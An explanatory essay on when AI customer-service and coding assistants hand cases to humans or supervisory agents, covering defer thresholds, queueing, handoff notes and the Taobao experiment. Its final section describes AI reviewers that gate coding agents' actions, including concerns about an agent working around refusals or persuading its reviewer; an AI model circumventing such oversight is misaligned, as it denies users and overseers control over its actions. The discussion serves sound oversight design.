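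But operators are better at some problems than others, so h varies from case to case. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) starts from this variation and introduces "learning to defer", which extends older work on declining to answer. It shows that the older approach is the special case in which the person who takes over has the same expected loss on every example. In the paper's example, a program that detects melanoma is poor at recognising a rare form without pigment. It should pass those cases to a doctor unless the doctor is even worse at recognising them, in which case the program should decide despite its uncertainty. Similarly, if the doctor is biased against some group of patients, a less biased program should keep more of that group's cases.

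Mozannar and Sontag turn this into a precise rule. Leaving aside the cost of the expert's time, the system should defer when the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right about this particular case. To learn when that is, they treat "defer" as one more answer the model can give, next to the real ones, and train it to minimise

−log P(correct answer) − e × log P(defer)

where e is 1 if the expert got the training example right and 0 if not. On examples the expert got wrong, the model is rewarded only for finding the correct answer. On the others it can also reduce its loss by deferring. Mozannar and Sontag prove that the best possible solution to this training problem is also the best division of work between model and expert.

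It is simpler to train the most accurate model possible, estimate separately how often the expert is right, and compare the two, but Mozannar and Sontag show how this can go wrong. In their example, an expert classifies the larger of two groups perfectly, and the model can only draw a straight line through the data. A model trained to be accurate on everything will probably do badly on both groups, so it would do better to learn the smaller group well and leave the larger one to the expert. A large language model is far more flexible than a straight line, so this particular failure may matter less for today's assistants, but developers still have to choose what to improve. If the hotel's operators are excellent at payment disputes, its developers should probably spend their time on the questions operators get wrong.

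The harder problem is getting data on whether the expert was right in the training cases, which both methods require. Madras and colleagues used partly simulated decision-makers because real records were hard to obtain and evaluate. Companies have a similar problem, since they seldom know what an operator would have done with a chat that the assistant didn't escalate. An operator's error rate can also change during a single conversation. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), an experiment at Alibaba, found that human help was much less effective once a customer's frustration had built up.

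### Asking one more question

An assistant that isn't sure enough to answer could ask the guest a question before deciding whether to hand over, such as whether the bank lists the second payment as "pending". Suppose that four times in five the reply would raise the probability of being right from 0.85 to 0.95, and one time in five it would lower it to 0.45. The average is still 0.85, but the reply would affect what the assistant does next. If the probability rose, the assistant would answer, at an expected cost of $3. If it fell, the assistant would hand over for $6. That averages $3.60, compared with $6 for handing over immediately, so the question is worth asking if the delay and annoyance cost less than $2.40.

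Shaikh makes this argument in general form, for a model that updates its estimate as it writes. The best policy still uses a threshold at every step, but the threshold can change between steps because the model has fewer chances left to learn more. Shaikh also proves a limit on the extra loss from using an inaccurate estimate, which depends on how badly calibrated the estimate is. Shaikh concludes that better calibration matters more than a more sophisticated rule, and that errors do the most damage when the model is confident.

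In one test, a small coding model could pass work to a larger one. Escalating partway through gave better results for the same cost than judging the small model's finished answer. The test used a single fixed threshold, so it supports early escalation but gives no evidence on the value of waiting.

### When the queue is long

Escalating to an available operator costs the hotel $6. When every operator is busy, the new case also delays everyone behind it in the queue. If that delay doubles the cost of escalating to $12, the threshold falls to 0.80 and the assistant should keep the case, because keeping it costs only $9. Whether the same guest reaches a person therefore depends on how busy the operators are.

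Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, argue that a fixed cost per escalation makes sense for workers paid by the task but not for a team of fixed size. They replace it with a "shadow price of capacity", which reflects the delay that one more case creates and so rises and falls with the backlog. The best policy sends people fewer cases as the backlog grows and more as the AI becomes less reliable. These adjustments can conflict. If the hotel changes its refund policy and the assistant keeps quoting the old one, the assistant needs the most help just when many guests are asking questions. Wang and Rachev show that beyond a certain point no policy can meet its safety standards without the queue growing forever.

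*Learning When to Automate* (Montanari, Scarsini and Perchet, 2026) gives a simple model of this limit. One request arrives in each time slot, a chatbot tries to resolve it, and a single human agent takes the failures. Suppose the chatbot at its best resolves 80% of requests. If the agent needs an average of four slots per failure, the work fills 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 of the agent's time, which is sustainable. At six slots it fills 1.2, and the queue grows whatever the threshold. The paper's method sets the agent's schedule and the spending on the chatbot together. It spends more on automation as the queue lengthens, and learns from experience how well the chatbot and the agent handle each type of request. The paper tests this method only in simulations.

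Reviewers are extremely scarce in content moderation. Facebook reported about 60 billion posts a month and 15,000 reviewers in spring 2023, or four million posts a month per reviewer (Lykouris and Weng, 2024, *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*). Platforms typically use fixed thresholds to decide which posts reviewers see. Lykouris and Weng instead send a post to a reviewer only if the harm this is likely to prevent outweighs the delay to other posts, which they estimate from the number of similar posts already waiting. In simulations, this did substantially better than rules that ignore congestion.

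They also identify a benefit of escalating that the break-even formula omits. Reviewers' decisions become training data, which the system gets only for the posts it sends to people. So it can be worth sending a post mainly to learn from the reviewer's decision, although their method allows only one such post in the queue at a time. Similarly, if the hotel's assistant is confidently wrong about the city's tourist tax and never escalates questions about it, operators will have no chance to correct it.

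A company can avoid estimating these prices by fixing the share of cases that people take, an approach called selective prediction or selective classification. If the hotel's staff can handle 10% of chats, the assistant hands over the 10% it is least sure about. This makes staffing easy to plan, but on a day with many difficult chats, the limit leaves out some that are well worth an operator's time, and on a day with few, it sends operators chats that aren't. This approach also ranks a doubtful answer about breakfast above a slightly less doubtful one about a stolen card, unless someone adds the cost of errors to the ranking.

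More recent methods account for both workload limits and differences between people. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) estimates how likely each team member is to decide a given case correctly, then assigns the whole batch to get as many cases right as possible without overloading anyone. According to *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026), most such assignment rules still come from past data. Its own method learns people's abilities while the system is running.

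All of this depends on counting the costs in full. *Queue & AI* (2026) shows that AI can relieve an overloaded team only if it reduces the total human attention each case needs, including the time spent checking its work and fixing errors that slipped through. If customers or another department have to deal with the errors, the AI looks cheaper than it is. For instance, the hotel might put the cost of a mistake at $20 by leaving out the guest's hour on the phone to the bank. The threshold would then drop from 0.90 to 0.70, and the assistant would keep a case it should hand over.

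### Gatekeepers and their incentives

Operations researchers have long studied a similar decision, in which a gatekeeper (a first-line worker such as a family doctor or call-centre agent) either tries to solve a problem or refers it to a specialist. Shumsky and Pinker (2003), in *Gatekeepers and Referrals in Services*, work out how often a gatekeeper should refer when success becomes less likely as problems get more complex. They then consider something the threshold rule ignores: the gatekeeper knows how hard each case is and how good they are at solving it, but the company doesn't. A bonus based on the referral rate alone doesn't always produce the best result, and the company may also need to reward the number of customers served.

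Hathaway (2022) describes a mid-sized American bank that penalized agents for transferring calls. Its managers had found that agents' transfer rates for requests for help accessing online banking ranged from 4% to 37%. In 2018 they introduced a scorecard on which each call started at 80 points, could earn up to 20 more for speed, and lost 20 if the agent transferred it. The median transfer rate in that queue fell from 13.6% to 8.9% within six months. Hathaway calls the change effective but gives no figures for how many customers had their problem solved, so agents may have avoided some transfers that customers needed.

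*The Gatekeeper's Dilemma* (Hathaway, Kagan and Dada, 2023) reports experiments based on this call centre, in which people who faced a fine for transferring did so even less often than the fine justified. Their response to information about congestion showed no such systematic bias. The people who tune an AI assistant may fear a lower score, even though the software doesn't. A team whose manager judges it by how few chats reach staff has much the same incentive as the bank's agents, and it can reduce transfers for every customer at once by changing one threshold.

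Human gatekeepers also respond to their own workload. *Gatekeepers at work* (Freeman, Savva and Scholtes, 2017) used data from a maternity unit and found that midwives with more patients referred more of them to specialists, but gave fewer epidurals to women with simpler needs. An AI assistant can talk to almost any number of customers at once, so its own workload gives it no reason to pass cases on. For an assistant, the workload that matters is that of the people who receive its cases.

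This might suggest that algorithms should make all referral decisions. *Algorithmic Gatekeeping*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, weighs the bad incentives of human gatekeepers against what they can learn by talking to customers, which the algorithm's data doesn't capture. When there is little of this extra information, the algorithm does better if

|a| > √v

where a measures how far incentives distort the human's decisions and v is the variance of the information only the human has. A language model that converses with the customer can pick up some of those cues itself, which probably strengthens the case for the algorithm. A hybrid, in which an algorithm screens cases before the gatekeeper sees them, reduces the number of needed referrals that gatekeepers fail to make, but not the number of unnecessary ones.

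Dada, Hathaway and Kagan (2026), in *Customer Service Operations*, model first-line staff, chatbots and experts together. A worker tries a list of solutions in order and, after each failure, can try the next, make an announced ("warm") transfer to an expert, or make a blind ("cold") one. The best policy depends on whether new customers are arriving and whether an expert is free. In over 95% of more than a million simulated cases, it was to make a set number of attempts for each level of congestion and then transfer. This gives some support to rules like Twilio's, to transfer after two failed attempts, provided the number changes with the queue.

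The model also suggests that a chatbot can improve the human service beside it. In one example, a company without a chatbot makes the most profit, 1.70 per period, with three first-line workers who transfer a customer after the first failed attempt. With a chatbot that resolves about 30% of requests, the best design is two workers who never transfer anyone, and profit rises to 2.82. These numbers depend on assumed wages and training costs, and under other assumptions the best design has no first-line staff, or no chatbot.

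Customers may also avoid the chatbot. In the experiments in *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service* (Kagan, Hathaway and Dada, 2025), people chose the chatbot less often than they would have if they only wanted to save time, largely because they were reluctant to start with a stage that might fail. Each failed first stage that customers remember could therefore cost the company more later, on top of the $6 or the $60.

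Dada and colleagues assume that a chatbot can only make cold transfers, which cost more because the expert has to start from the beginning. That assumption is out of date for assistants that pass on a transcript and a note. If a good note halves the hotel's cost of escalating to $3, the threshold rises from 0.90 to 0.95, and the assistant should hand over some cases that it previously should have kept.

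## What happens when a person takes over

A note saves the operator time only if it has the right facts and the operator reads it. Intercom's *AI-Human Collaboration in Support*, a guide for managers, recommends that the note cover what the customer asked for, what information Fin collected, what its checks found, why it stopped and what the operator should do next. In the guide's example, a customer wants a $299 refund. The note explains that the invoice is 34 days old, the policy allows refunds for 30 days, and the customer has an Enterprise plan, so the operator should talk to the account manager before saying no. The guide contrasts this with "Customer wanted help with their account", which leaves the operator to start again.

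### What the operator receives

How much of this the operator receives depends on the software. In Intercom's own helpdesk, Fin by default summarises the chat, opens a new conversation for the operator with the summary as an internal note, and closes the old one. According to Intercom's *Escalate to a human*, a business whose own AI system controls Fin can add up to 10,000 characters of background, which the operator sees above the summary and the customer never sees. Fin for Platforms, a version that works without Intercom's helpdesk, does not pass on this background. It closes its conversation and relies on the business's software to bring in a person.

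Twilio's handoff tool sends reference numbers for the conversation and the customer's profile, along with any labels the developer defines, such as department and priority. The receiving software can use the labels to choose a queue, but it has to use the reference numbers to look up what the customer said. The transfer starts as soon as the model calls the tool in a text chat, but on a phone call it starts only after the caller has heard the assistant's last sentence.

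Facts can be lost in a handoff even when the software works as designed. Microsoft's Copilot Studio merges the values that an assistant has stored during a conversation before handing it over. If two topics use the same name for a value, it keeps only the most recent one. Suppose the hotel's payments topic stores the disputed €180 as "amount", and its restaurant topic stores the €15 price of breakfast as "amount" too. If a guest reports the double charge and then asks about breakfast, the operator will see a disputed amount of €15. The right figure is still in the transcript, but the operator may not have time to read it.

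A wrong note can be worse than no note. Suppose the assistant hands over the double charge because it is only 85% sure that the second payment is a temporary hold. If its note just says "second payment is a pending hold", the operator may repeat this to the guest without checking. The hotel would then have paid $6 for an operator and kept most of the original risk. According to Intercom's guide, operators needn't rerun a lookup Fin has already done, which is sensible for a fact such as the customer's plan but risky for a conclusion. A note that separates what the assistant looked up from what it inferred would help.

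None of this ensures that the operator has understood the case. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) finds that Microsoft, Intercom and Salesforce all document how their handoff features pass context to the operator, but not any test of whether the operator has taken it in. As an indirect check, Intercom suggests comparing how long operators spend on chats that arrive with a note and on chats they handle from the start. If the times are the same, operators may be ignoring the notes. But the chats Fin passes on are probably harder than average, so equal times could also mean the notes are saving a lot of work.

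Customers can often tell when the context has been lost. In *Insights from Customers' Chats with Bots and Human Agents*, Astvansh (2025) analysed nearly 500,000 chats from an American shoe retailer in 2020 and 2021. The retailer's bot could only answer simple questions, and 22% of the chats it started were transferred to a person. Customers most often wanted a person for help with shipping and payment. Astvansh located the transfer in each transcript by searching for the default message "Hello, how can I assist you today?" Customers who had just explained a payment problem to the bot got the same greeting as those who had just arrived.

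### The queue, the message and the wait

Some businesses require the assistant to collect information before handing over. By default, Salesforce's AI phone agent transfers callers as soon as they ask for a person, before it can collect any information. In *The Art of the Handoff*, a guide to the agent, Salesforce recommends configuring the handoff instead. One sample instruction allows escalation only after the caller has given an email address, and another only after the agent has opened a case.

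This saves the operator some typing, but a caller who can't remember which email address they used may not get through. It may also make already annoyed callers more annoyed. *When chatbots fail*, a study based on 23 interviews, lists excessive requests for personal information and poor integration with human staff among the ways chatbots let users down. Some users coped by withdrawing. The time spent on such questions would presumably count towards the 15-minute limit for chatbots covered by California's new law.

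When handing over, Intercom recommends that the assistant tell the customer which team will take over, that the team will have everything the customer has already said, and when it will reply. Research at QUT, an Australian university, found that customers were less likely to become aggressive after a chatbot failed them if they had learned early that a person was available. This suggests mentioning the option near the start. Intercom's experience is a reason not to press it, since most customers accept an early offer of a person even when Fin could have helped.

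The message is only useful if it is true. In *office hours when using Fin AI*, a thread on Intercom's forum, a business reports that when customers asked for a person after closing time, Fin showed them the message "routing to a live agent". The chat then sat in a list of unassigned conversations, and the customers didn't know whether anyone would reply. An Intercom engineer answered that the business couldn't add its office hours to the default message without building a more advanced workflow.

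*Fin escalates outside office hours, breaks flow, and creates backlog* (Meinhardt, 2026) describes the same kind of failure at a telecoms company in more detail. When Fin determined at night that a customer needed a person, it sent a message, often twice, saying the office was closed. It then stopped responding, leaving the conversation open and unassigned. Until about a month earlier, Fin had continued the conversation after the message and closed inactive chats itself.

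Intercom's support team suggested turning off escalation outside office hours. The company tried this and soon reversed it, because Fin told customers that it couldn't connect them to a person, without explaining that the office was closed. Fin also stopped following the company's guidance about which cases need a person, such as cancellations. An extra step in the workflow eventually fixed the problem.

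This is one company's account of its own configuration, but a router with perfect accuracy would have had the same trouble. The software correctly identified customers who needed a person, but the next step assumed that someone was available. Zendesk, another maker of support software, documents a similar arrangement, in which out-of-office messages go out only after the handoff, when the AI can no longer reply. A hotel guest who writes at midnight would therefore learn that the payments team is unavailable only once the assistant can no longer help with anything else.

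When staff are available, the customer usually still has to wait. Kagan and colleagues asked 400 people about a recent contact with customer service. Over three-quarters of chatbot users waited less than a minute, compared with between a quarter and a third of live-agent users. The chatbots solved between 34% and 42% of the problems, and the live agents solved between 79% and 87%. Customers whose problems the chatbot fails to solve therefore go through an unsuccessful conversation before they join the queue for an agent.

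Kagan and colleagues traced people's reluctance to start with a bot to two separate causes. People did not know how long it would take, and they disliked the transfer itself, which they would give up time to avoid even when the researchers removed the uncertainty. The researchers suggest showing average waiting times and giving customers the bot could not help a shorter wait for a person than others. They estimate that these remedies could cut staffing costs by up to 19.7% in a moderately busy system, because more people would be willing to try the bot first.

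An operator can also reply too fast. Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas of Harvard studied 138 service agents and more than 250,000 conversations over a year in which a company gave its agents AI-written suggestions. According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*, agents with suggestions replied 22% faster, and customers generally liked the faster replies. But customers who had just come from a failed bot suspected that a very quick reply came from another bot, and slower replies improved their mood. The data are from December 2020 to November 2021, according to the *Web Appendices for Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats*. That was before ChatGPT, so customers may judge speed differently now. It seems better for an operator to mention something specific from the note than to delay a reply to seem human.

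Finally, someone has to decide when the assistant takes over again. In Zendesk, the operator remains the first to respond until the case is "closed", which by default happens four days after the operator marks it "solved". A business can set this delay to anything from zero to 28 days. The default can send the hotel's guests to the wrong place. A guest who returns two days after the case is solved to ask about parking reaches the payments team in the old conversation, and can't start a new one with the assistant. A guest who returns on the fifth day because the refund never came gets the assistant instead of the payments team.

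### How Taobao divided the work

Documentation can describe how a transfer should work, but it can't show whether the person who takes over solves the problem. Some of the most detailed evidence on that comes from an experiment Alibaba ran on Taobao from 15 to 31 August 2024. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, a paper by researchers at Alibaba and three universities, reported the results in May 2026.

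The experiment involved 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats. The workers were remote freelancers who typically had three chats open at once. Alibaba assigned 302 of them at random to supervise an AI agent, and the other 345 continued to work without one.

The AI agent took only chats about standard problems, which the researchers call "AI-eligible" and which made up 5.8% of all chats. More than half of the chats it handled were about payments. It identified the problem, asked follow-up questions and applied the same decision trees that human workers use. A designated worker could watch each chat and step in at any time. Two programs also monitored each chat, one for signs of frustration and the other for requests the AI couldn't handle. When either program raised an alarm, the worker took over and finished the chat.

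The same workers handled their other chats, the "AI-ineligible" 94%, from start to finish. Workers in the control group handled both kinds themselves. Alibaba labelled chats in both groups as eligible or ineligible, so the researchers could compare the AI's chats with similar ones that people handled throughout.

The study measured how long each chat took, how the customer rated it from 1 to 5, and whether the customer came back about the same problem within seven days. The share who came back, called the retrial rate, was 43% across the study, so many problems remained unsolved after the first chat, whoever handled it. Customers rated only 17% of chats, with an average score of 3.57.

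To estimate the effect of the AI, the researchers used data from the two weeks before the experiment as well. They compared the change in each supervising worker's daily results with the change among control workers over the same days:

outcome = β × Treat + worker effect + day effect + controls + error

Treat is 1 for a worker who has the AI on that day and 0 otherwise. The worker effect accounts for lasting differences between workers, and the day effect accounts for anything that affected everyone that day, such as a sale. β is the average effect of having the AI.

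For AI-eligible chats, ratings fell by 0.412 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.19 to 0.64. The paper also reports that these chats were 16.8% shorter, but duration was measured on a logarithmic scale, where a coefficient of β corresponds to a change of e^β − 1. The coefficient of −0.168 is therefore a fall of about 15.5%. The gap between the reported and converted percentages is small here but large for some of the later figures.

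The researchers conclude that the AI had little effect on retrials. They estimate an increase of 2.3 percentage points, which isn't statistically significant, with a confidence interval from a fall of about half a point to a rise of five. When they repeated the analysis by the hour instead of by the day, the increase was 2.5 points and was statistically significant. It is fair to say that there was no clear change in retrials, but this isn't evidence that the AI's chats solved just as many problems.

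### The chats the AI never touched

Workers who supervised the AI also saw changes in the chats they handled entirely themselves. Ratings rose by 0.091 points and duration fell by 1.8%, with no change in retrials. The researchers attribute this to the AI freeing up the workers' attention. Supervising workers switched away from these chats slightly less often and, during each one, spent six fewer seconds on other chats, out of an average of 213 seconds.

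That is a small shift in attention, and the AI hadn't removed much work, since it completed only about a third of its chats without help, or roughly 2% of all chats. Pay might be part of the explanation. Alibaba paid workers a fee per chat and, for AI-ineligible chats, multiplied it by a quality bonus. For AI-eligible chats, the paper mentions only payment by volume, whether the AI or the worker handled them. A worker with three chats open would then have had a good reason to focus on the two that the AI wasn't handling. The random assignment is evidence that the gain is real, but I would want to see it repeated before designing jobs around it.

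Because these chats outnumber the AI's by about sixteen to one, a small gain in them offset the large loss in the others. Across all chats, ratings rose by 0.055 points, which is not statistically significant. If the AI took on more chats and both effects stayed the same size per chat, they would cancel out once about 18% of chats were AI-eligible. Beyond that, customers would be less satisfied overall. The effects would probably change, though, since an AI that took on more work would also free up more attention.

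### Which chats lost the ratings

To see when human help worked, the researchers divided 11,069 of the AI's chats into four groups. In technical escalations, the monitoring program detected a request beyond the AI's abilities. In emotional escalations, it detected frustration or doubt. In the third group, the worker took over before either alarm, and in the fourth, nobody took over. The researchers then compared the results of each chat with those of a similar chat from the control group.

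| How the chat went | Share of the AI's chats | Change in duration, as published | Change in duration, converted from logs | Change in retrial rate (points) | Change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical escalation | 44.1% | +19.1% | +21% | +0.4 (not significant) | −0.007 (not significant) |
| Emotional escalation | 8.6% | +40.8% | +50% | +6.0 | −0.928 |
| Worker stepped in first | 12.3% | +9.5% | +10% | −3.2 (borderline) | −0.524 |
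| No escalation | 35.0% | −64.6% | −48% | −0.6 (not significant) | −0.858 |

Customers rated technical escalations about the same as chats that a person had handled throughout, and got in touch again no more often, so the main drawback of starting with the AI was the extra time. Emotional escalations went badly on every measure. When workers stepped in on their own initiative, ratings were lower, but fewer customers may have got in touch again.

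Emotional escalations were too rare to explain most of the fall in ratings, although the researchers and the coverage of their study focus on them. Multiplying each group's change in rating by its share of chats and adding the results gives a total fall of about 0.45 points, close to the 0.412 from the randomised comparison. Chats that never reached a person account for about two-thirds of that total, and emotional escalations for less than a fifth. Even if workers had handled every emotional escalation perfectly, most of the fall would have remained.

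Customers in those chats came back no more often than those who had dealt with a person, so the researchers infer that the customers disliked the AI's manner, not its solutions. That seems plausible, but some of them may also have wanted a person and not said so in a way the monitoring program recognised.

### What the matching can't settle

Alibaba assigned workers at random, which supports the results for AI-eligible and ineligible chats as a whole. The comparison between types of escalation doesn't have the same support, because escalations weren't assigned at random. Whether a chat became an emotional escalation depended on what the AI said, how the customer reacted and when the monitoring program detected a problem.

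The researchers tried to deal with this by matching each of the AI's chats with one in the control group that had the same kind of problem, a similar customer and a worker with a similar record. They also matched chats on the negative emotion and urgency of the customer's first message, as graded by a language model. The pairs look very alike at the start of the chat, but the emotional escalations happened because of something later in the chat, which this matching doesn't account for.

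This comparison could show a fall in ratings even if neither the AI nor the worker who took over did anything wrong. Suppose the AI and the control workers each handle 100 identical chats, and in each group nine customers become angry for a reason nobody can help, such as a refund that the bank has delayed. Angry customers give an average rating of 2.6 and the others 3.6. The monitoring program flags the AI's nine angry customers. Matching pairs them with nine control chats that began in the same way, but most of those customers stayed calm, so their average is about 3.5. The comparison then shows a fall of 0.9 points, almost exactly what the researchers found.

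The AI presumably did frustrate some customers whom a person wouldn't have, so the real effect is unlikely to be zero. But the 0.928 and the six-point rise in retrials could both be considerable overestimates of the harm. A fairer comparison would run the same monitoring program over the control group's chats and look at customers who became angry with a person.

For chats with no escalation, the same bias favours the AI, because these chats went smoothly enough to set off no alarm, while the control chats included some difficult ones. Ratings still fell by 0.858 points, which makes this the more convincing of the two large falls, though it has received less attention.

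### Less effort, or less left to do?

The researchers argue that emotional escalations went badly partly because the workers made less effort. Lauren Xiaoyuan Lu, one of the researchers, explains in Tuck School of Business's *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle* that workers do this because they know how hard it is to win back a frustrated customer, a response psychologists call learned helplessness.

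After taking over, workers sent an average of 8.9 messages in emotional escalations, compared with 10.0 in technical escalations and 9.9 where they had stepped in themselves. A language model graded these messages and classed the worker as proactive in 44% of emotional escalations and 57% or 58% of the others. On scales from 1 to 3, workers in emotional escalations scored 1.47 for seeking information and 1.71 for offering solutions, compared with 1.57 and 1.86 in technical escalations. Empathy scores were about the same in every group.

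These differences are larger than chance would explain, but most are modest. The researchers also cite weaker differences. For example, workers replied after 21.0 seconds in emotional escalations and 20.0 seconds in technical ones, but the confidence intervals overlap, as do those for the number of exchanges after the takeover.

The researchers also point out that workers accounted for only 43% of the exchanges in emotional escalations, compared with 65% in technical ones. We can infer little about effort from this difference, because workers took part in about five exchanges either way. Their share was lower in emotional escalations because the AI had been talking for longer before they arrived, for about seven exchanges rather than three.

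A worker might also write less for other reasons. The AI may have asked a frustrated customer for the order number and the screenshot before the handover, leaving the worker less to ask. The customer may have already rejected the only available solution, or stopped replying. The grading could also have exaggerated the gap. The researchers checked it against human judgements of 500 chats and found close agreement, but they had told the grading model to give lower scores when a chat was short or contained little evidence. A worker who had less to say would therefore tend to get a lower score, however hard they were trying.

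The findings on timing have a similar problem. The researchers found that emotional escalations came late, after negative feeling had built up, while technical escalations and workers' own interventions came earlier. They conclude that stepping in early keeps a chat recoverable and the worker motivated. But they measured lateness as a fraction of the whole chat, including the part after the takeover. If a customer leaves soon after the worker arrives, the takeover will appear late even if it came after only three exchanges. Workers could also choose when to step in, and may have picked chats they thought they could save.

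Early intervention is still a sensible policy for the hotel. If the assistant has misunderstood a guest twice, a third attempt seems unlikely to help, and an operator costs the same either way. We can't tell from the Taobao data how much better an earlier takeover would have been. Alibaba could have measured this by setting the frustration alarm to go off sooner in a random half of the chats.

The AI in the experiment dates from May 2024, and newer models would probably need human help less often. The difficulties for the person taking over may change less, because the cases a more capable AI passes on, though fewer, will be the ones it has already tried hardest to solve.

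### Specialists or mixed jobs

Taobao's supervising workers watched the AI while serving their own customers. The alternative is to use specialists who only supervise and take over. The researchers expect that specialists would notice trouble sooner because they would have no other customers waiting. But they would deal with frustrated people all day and might gradually forget how to handle a case from the beginning. Lu suggests extra training, incentives and recognition for anyone in that role. Switching to specialists would also remove whatever raised ratings in the chats that workers handled without the AI.

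Every supervising worker at Taobao had the mixed job, so the experiment allows no direct comparison. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) gives some idea of how different workers might cope. It describes a telemarketing experiment with 3,144 customers and 40 sales agents, some of whom had a chatbot that spoke to customers first and filtered out those who weren't interested. The less skilled agents reported stress and lower morale, and they became slower because the customers who reached them were harder. The more skilled agents worked as fast as before or faster, and said they were more motivated. If the same is true in customer service, an assistant that resolves the easy cases makes the job harder, especially for new staff. It also takes away the cases they would have learned on.

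The pattern reverses when the AI works beside the person. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested an assistant on Taobao that diagnosed the customer's problem and suggested a reply, which the worker could use, change or ignore. Chats became faster and ratings rose, while repeat contacts within three days did not change significantly. The weakest workers gained the most, but the top fifth received lower ratings and had more customers come back. These top workers spent more time away from the current chat when they used the tool, which suggests that it disrupted a routine that had been working well.

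Together, the two Taobao experiments suggest that customers care a good deal about who is talking to them. Ratings rose when a person used the AI's suggestions and fell when the AI talked to customers directly. The daily or average figures showed no clear change in how many customers had to come back in either experiment. The comparison is loose, because the two systems handled different problems at different times. But a company that wants higher ratings and has enough staff might do better to have people talk to customers, using suggestions from the AI.

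Mixed jobs can also make staff feel worse. Zhang and Narayandas, in *Impact of AI Adoption on the Sentiment of Customer Service Agents*, studied a meal delivery company that gave its chat agents AI assistance. Agents who worked only in chat reported feeling better, especially newer and weaker ones. Agents who also worked in other channels felt worse. Zhang and Narayandas think these agents began comparing the rest of their work with the part where they had help. Supervising an AI differs from receiving its suggestions, so the findings may not apply to supervisors, but a company that mixes the two kinds of work should probably ask its staff about both.

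Klarna, a Swedish payments firm, replaced most of its customer service representatives with AI in 2024 to save money. According to Tuck School of Business, the company found that the AI struggled with complex problems and nuanced conversations, and later scaled the system down and brought people back. Tuck doesn't report how many people returned or how many more problems they solved, so the case is weak evidence for any particular mix of AI and people.

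Alibaba gave the AI agent to all of its Taobao service workers on 1 September 2024, the day after the experiment ended. That left no control group, so nobody could find out whether the supervisors' skills or patience declined over more than seventeen days.

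## Escalation to a supervisory agent

On Taobao, a worker could watch every chat the AI handled. Many companies can't spare people for that, especially at night. A second AI system can decide a case in seconds at any hour, usually for far less than an operator costs. If such a system could check the hotel assistant's conclusion about the second payment for ten cents instead of $6, and were always right, the escalation threshold would rise from 0.90 to 0.998. The assistant should then have almost every doubtful answer checked.

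Most of the published evidence comes from coding agents, which write and run programs on a user's computer and may need permission many times a day. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give illustrative figures for how OpenAI's staff use Codex, the company's coding agent. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stay inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits the damage an agent can do. Each of the other 720 would once have stopped the work until a person approved it. Now a reviewing agent approves 713 and refuses seven. Codex finds a safer alternative for four of the seven, which leaves three for a person.

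### Taking over, reviewing and coordinating

A supervisory agent can take over the work, rule on a single action, or assign work to other agents.

Takeovers are already common in coding tools. Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026), in *The Handoff Tax*, name Kiro, Codex and Claude Code as tools in which the user can switch to a stronger model partway through a task. A model cascade makes the switch automatically. A cheap model tries first, and the system calls a more capable one if the first attempt looks inadequate. If the cheap model costs c per case, the strong one costs C, and the system escalates a share s of cases, the average cost is c + s × C. That is less than using the strong model for everything only if

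s < 1 − c/C

A model that costs a tenth as much as the supervisory model saves money if the system escalates fewer than 90% of cases. If it costs half as much, the limit is 50%.

Anthropic offers an alternative in which the stronger model advises the cheaper one, which stays in charge. According to Anthropic's *Advisor tool*, the cheaper model decides when to call the advisor, which reads the whole transcript and returns a plan or correction. Anthropic's *Escalate hard decisions with the advisor tool* lists typical moments for such calls in Claude Code, the company's coding agent: before committing to an approach, when the same error keeps recurring, and before declaring a task finished.

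Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) reports that adding an Opus advisor to the mid-priced Sonnet raised its score on a coding test by 2.7 percentage points and cut the cost per task by 11.9%. But Sonnet used extended reasoning only when it worked alone, so some of the saving may come from that difference. The smaller Haiku model gained more on a web research test, where its score rose from 19.7% to 41.2%. When Anthropic prompted models to consult the advisor on their second turn, on tasks where they would normally have waited until the seventh or later, performance dropped by three or four points, presumably because the advisor had little information that early.

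When Codex asks to do something outside its sandbox, such as change a file elsewhere on the computer, a separate reviewer agent approves or refuses the request but never does the task itself. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, after a refusal Codex receives the reason and an instruction not to pursue the same result by a workaround. It must find a materially safer way or ask the user. After three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, the software interrupts the turn. The user can override a refusal for one more attempt at that exact action, though the reviewer may refuse it again.

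OpenAI's reviewer sees Codex's visible messages and the results of its commands. The reviewer in Claude Code's "auto mode" sees only the user's messages and the actions Claude proposes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the engineers removed Claude's messages to stop Claude from talking the reviewer into a bad decision. In their tests, including those messages and the results of commands also made the reviewer less accurate. But without them, the reviewer can't check whether Claude looked up a job number or invented it.

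Companies also use AI reviewers in customer service. Google Cloud's *Supervisor assist overview* describes software that monitors AI agents' conversations and escalates some to human supervisors. Sierra, which builds customer-facing agents, uses AI "supervisors" to review other agents' work, according to Sequoia Capital's *Sierra Co-Founder Clay Bavor on Making Customer-Facing AI Agents Delightful*.

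A coordinator divides work among other agents. The hotel's coordinator might send the double charge to a billing agent and a parking question to a bookings agent, then take back whatever they can't finish. *ShopEase* also has a coordinator, but its main results measure how well its search finds the right policy, not whether the coordinator helps.

In Amazon's Health AI, which has been used with patients, "core agents" talk with the patient and "sub-agents" do single jobs, such as fetching a laboratory result or checking a pharmacy's stock, according to HIT Consultant (2026). Other agents review the conversation as it happens and bring in a clinician if the system is uncertain or detects an emergency. An executive quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Amazon launches health AI agent on its website* says automated checks evaluate every interaction and only "a fraction" go on to human clinicians. This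 claim is hard to assess because "a fraction" could mean one in three or one in a thousand.

### The cost of inheriting someone else's work

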